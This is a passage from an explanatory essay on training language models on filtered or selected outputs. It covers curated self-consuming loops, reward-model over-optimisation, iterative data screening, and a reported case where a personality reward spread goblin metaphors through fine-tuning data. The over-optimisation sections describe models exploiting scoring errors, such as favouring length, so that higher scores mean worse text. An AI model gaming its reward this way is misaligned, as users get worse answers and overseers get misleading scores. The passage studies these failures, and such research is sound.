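The model did benefit from writing its own training text, since fine-tuning on the least toxic 2% of 7.5 million web documents reached only 43%. The filter may not account for all of the improvement, though, because *UniDetox* reports that even unfiltered text from GPT-2 XL made other models less toxic. The Nvidia researchers also used Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the results, which probably made the improvement look larger.

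### What happens when the selection is repeated

A curation model gives graded scores, so it can keep changing the language model after every output would pass a yes-or-no filter. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study the long-run effect of this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick a favourite, and the favourites end up in the training data for later models.

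In their model of this process, the current generator draws K outputs independently, and someone picks one of them. If r(x) is the score of output x, then

chance of picking xᵢ = e^r(xᵢ) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K))

High-scoring outputs are usually, but not always, selected. The next generator trains only on the selected outputs. The proofs assume that it learns their distribution perfectly, that scores have an upper limit, and that the first generator has some chance of producing outputs at or near that limit.

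Under these assumptions, the average of e^r rises in every round until all outputs have the highest score that the first generator could reach. The gain in each round is at least proportional to how much e^r varies between outputs, so selection slows down as the outputs become more alike. When K is very large, a round has a simple effect:

new probability ∝ old probability · e^r(x)

Suppose a model writes two kinds of story equally often, and one kind scores 0.1 higher. Each round raises the odds of the higher-scoring kind by about 11%, which few people would notice. After 50 rounds, its odds are 148 times as high, and it makes up 99.3% of the stories. A small K slows this down because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round.

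Ferbach and colleagues connect this result to RLHF, which trains a model to score highly but penalises it for moving away from the original model. With large K, t rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t, so each further round amounts to weakening the penalty without anyone changing a setting.

The researchers showed the loss of variety on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When they scored images by a classifier's estimate of how likely each was to show an aeroplane, the generator ended up making almost only aeroplanes. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This score wasn't meant to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions grew steadily more uneven. The same could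 happen with text if a reward model scores African-American English slightly lower than mainstream English, as Mire and colleagues found. The dialect would become a little rarer with each round and could nearly disappear after many.

Mixing in real data limits the drift. If each round uses λ parts of selected outputs to one part of original data, then the shift from the original distribution never exceeds

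−ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, selected outputs make up a sixth of the training data, and the shift stays below 0.92, the shift that a filter rejecting 60% of generations would cause. The guarantee applies only when λ is below 1/(K − 1), so with four candidates the selected outputs must make up less than a quarter of the data. In the CIFAR-10 test they made up a third, but the classes still stayed roughly balanced while the average score rose and then levelled off.

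Real data helps less when someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this on the same photographs and found that a limited amount of real data did not counteract the manipulation.

### Does the filter set a ceiling?

Ferbach's result implies that selection can't take a model beyond the best outputs it could already produce. In the LessWrong post *Bootstrapping Language Models*, the blogger harsimony (2022) argued that the filter sets the limit. The example is a hypothetical model that writes short stories, trains on the good ones and repeats the process. Its stories should improve until the filter can no longer tell good stories from very good ones. If people do the filtering, the limit is their ability to judge stories.

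Another blogger, Gwern, replied that the filter "may not be all that important" and that the better question is where new information comes from. A program that learns Go by playing itself keeps improving because the rules determine who wins, so every game produces new information. French has no such rules, but OpenAI had still made a small GPT-3 much better at translating into French by fine-tuning it on a large GPT-3's translations. Gwern's explanation was that the small model had already learned the French but did not reliably identify the task, and the examples made the task clear. This works only once, because more practice can't teach a model the gender of a noun that was not in its training data.

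harsimony answered that in self-play the opponent acts as the filter. Against an opponent who moves at random, a program soon wins every game and stops improving. Against a far stronger one it loses every game and learns nothing either. Gwern accepted that some learning methods would fail in this way, but a program that copied the stronger player's moves would get about 80 good examples from every game.

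For filters against unwanted text, harsimony's view seems closer to the truth. The classifier is the loop's only source of information about what people object to, and nothing equivalent to the rules of Go would reveal that it has misclassified a scene.

Gwern's point about hidden abilities fits an experiment in which people wrote the training examples. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on 80 question-and-answer examples of 40 to 340 words each. The set was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's training data. The researchers first wrote positions on how the model should respond in eight sensitive areas, such as violence, health and politics. For example, they decided that it should not diagnose illnesses and should encourage people facing violence to seek help. They then wrote answers that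 followed these positions, and revised the set after testing the models.

For each size of model, three people rated 120 outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models did better than both the original GPT-3 and models fine-tuned on a similar amount of text in a similar style, so the gain didn't come just from practice with well-written answers. Performance on other tasks didn't suffer. The effect was stronger in larger models, as one would expect if the examples mainly bring out behaviour that a model has already learned. However, Wang, Ping and colleagues found that larger models needed more training to become less toxic. It may be difficult for larger models to unlearn a way of answering questions that they learned from the web, even if they pick up a new one quickly.

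A developer can write a sample answer that the model would almost never produce, whereas a filter can only accept answers that the model generates. But the test used only 40 prompts, and OpenAI left open how well the method would work on real users' prompts. It also asked who should be consulted about the values in the samples. That question is easier to discuss when the values are in 80 texts that anyone can read than when they are encoded in a classifier's parameters.

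### When a higher score means a worse text

A learned score only approximates what people want, so developers who select too strongly for it start to select for its mistakes. This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that the large model had ranked, selected outputs with the smaller models, and scored those outputs with the large one.

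True quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-K sampling, the gain in true quality followed

gain = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the shift from the original model, α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how fast the errors catch up. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt. Beyond that, more candidates make the chosen answer worse. The researchers settled on the formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with 60,000, where it still predicted the results well.

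The fall in quality requires scoring errors that grow as outputs become more unusual, because random noise alone wouldn't cause it. Suppose each score is true quality plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors vary as much as quality does. An answer that scores two points above average will then be one point better on average. Half the apparent gain is false, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of an error that can grow. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop being useful. In other experiments, they had seen models trained this way give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

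Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, penalising the shift from the original model worked no better than stopping early. The researchers calculated that collecting new labels between rounds should help, but they didn't test this or repeated fine-tuning on selected outputs. Repeated fine-tuning relies on the same kind of score, so it carries the same danger, and each round moves the model further from the original.

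Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, as DPO does. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

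Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and the shift)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Once the shift exceeds ln M, moving further from the original model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the limit by only about 41%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the best results closely, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The diminishing returns are therefore better established than the square root. Like Gao's study, this one measured "true" quality with a model, so neither captures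 cases where people's labels differ from what they really want.

### A model that screens its successor's training data

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young 2025, since revised) proposes repeatedly filtering the original training documents rather than a model's outputs. A developer trains a model on the whole collection and has it score every document against a written set of principles. The developer removes those it scores as too harmful, trains a new model on the rest, and has the new model screen the remaining documents again. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3, but Young knows of no systematic study of repeating the process.

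The paper presents an argument without experiments, as Young acknowledges. It proves that the process must eventually stop, because each round can only remove documents and there are finitely many of them. This holds for any filter, including one that deletes everything, so it doesn't show that the final collection is good. The paper also claims that if every round removes the same fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If instead the first round removed 80% and the second removed half of the rest, 90% would be gone.

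But the second round catches nothing if the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one. Young hopes that a model trained on cleaner text will judge better, because harmful text will look unusual to it. But in the earlier experiments on toxicity, filtering the training data made models worse at recognising toxic text. Young lists this as the main uncertainty.

The paper also claims that the overlap between useful and harmful text limits how much useful text is lost. This does not account for false positives. Repeated screening with a filter as imprecise as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* could remove a great deal of harmless text.

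The proposal's best feature is that reviewers can read samples of the final collection to check what a model learned from, which is easier than interpreting its parameters. They could still miss harm that arises from combining individually harmless documents, and Young thinks repeated filtering might make such combinations a larger part of the remaining danger.

### What the user gains and loses

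Training on accepted outputs saves the user from waiting for redraws, since the first generation is more likely to be acceptable. It also leaves no separate filter that someone could switch off. Redwood's second step, which it did not carry out, would have had both advantages by training its story generator against the injury classifier. But as with other fine-tuning, the model can still write the unwanted text.

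After training a model on the outputs a filter accepts, the developer can no longer change the filter's threshold separately from the model. Suppose battle scenes make up 20% of a model's acceptable text, and the filter rejects 25% of acceptable text overall but 80% of the battle scenes. Battle scenes then make up only about 5% of the accepted text. A model trained on that text will seldom write them, and loosening the filter afterwards won't restore them. The developer would have to return to the original model and train it again. Serving adults and children under different rules might mean keeping two models.

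Mistakes in the score also become harder to trace once the model has learned them as habits. According to The Deep Feed (2026), OpenAI explained in late April 2026 why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. A score meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with creature metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the habit could then spread as the model wrote more such answers, some of them became fine-tuning data, and training on that data strengthened the habit. Retiring the personality in March reduced mentions of goblins in one model, but the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned out to contain many, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Goblins are easy to notice and search for, but a score that slightly favoured one dialect, or stories without gay characters, would not have produced an odd word to look up.

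Customers of closed models are now less able to choose these habits themselves. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which a developer supplies a program that grades the model's responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. A new customer who wants a different balance between battle scenes and safety can still filter the output of OpenAI's model, but can't use this service to train the model for it.
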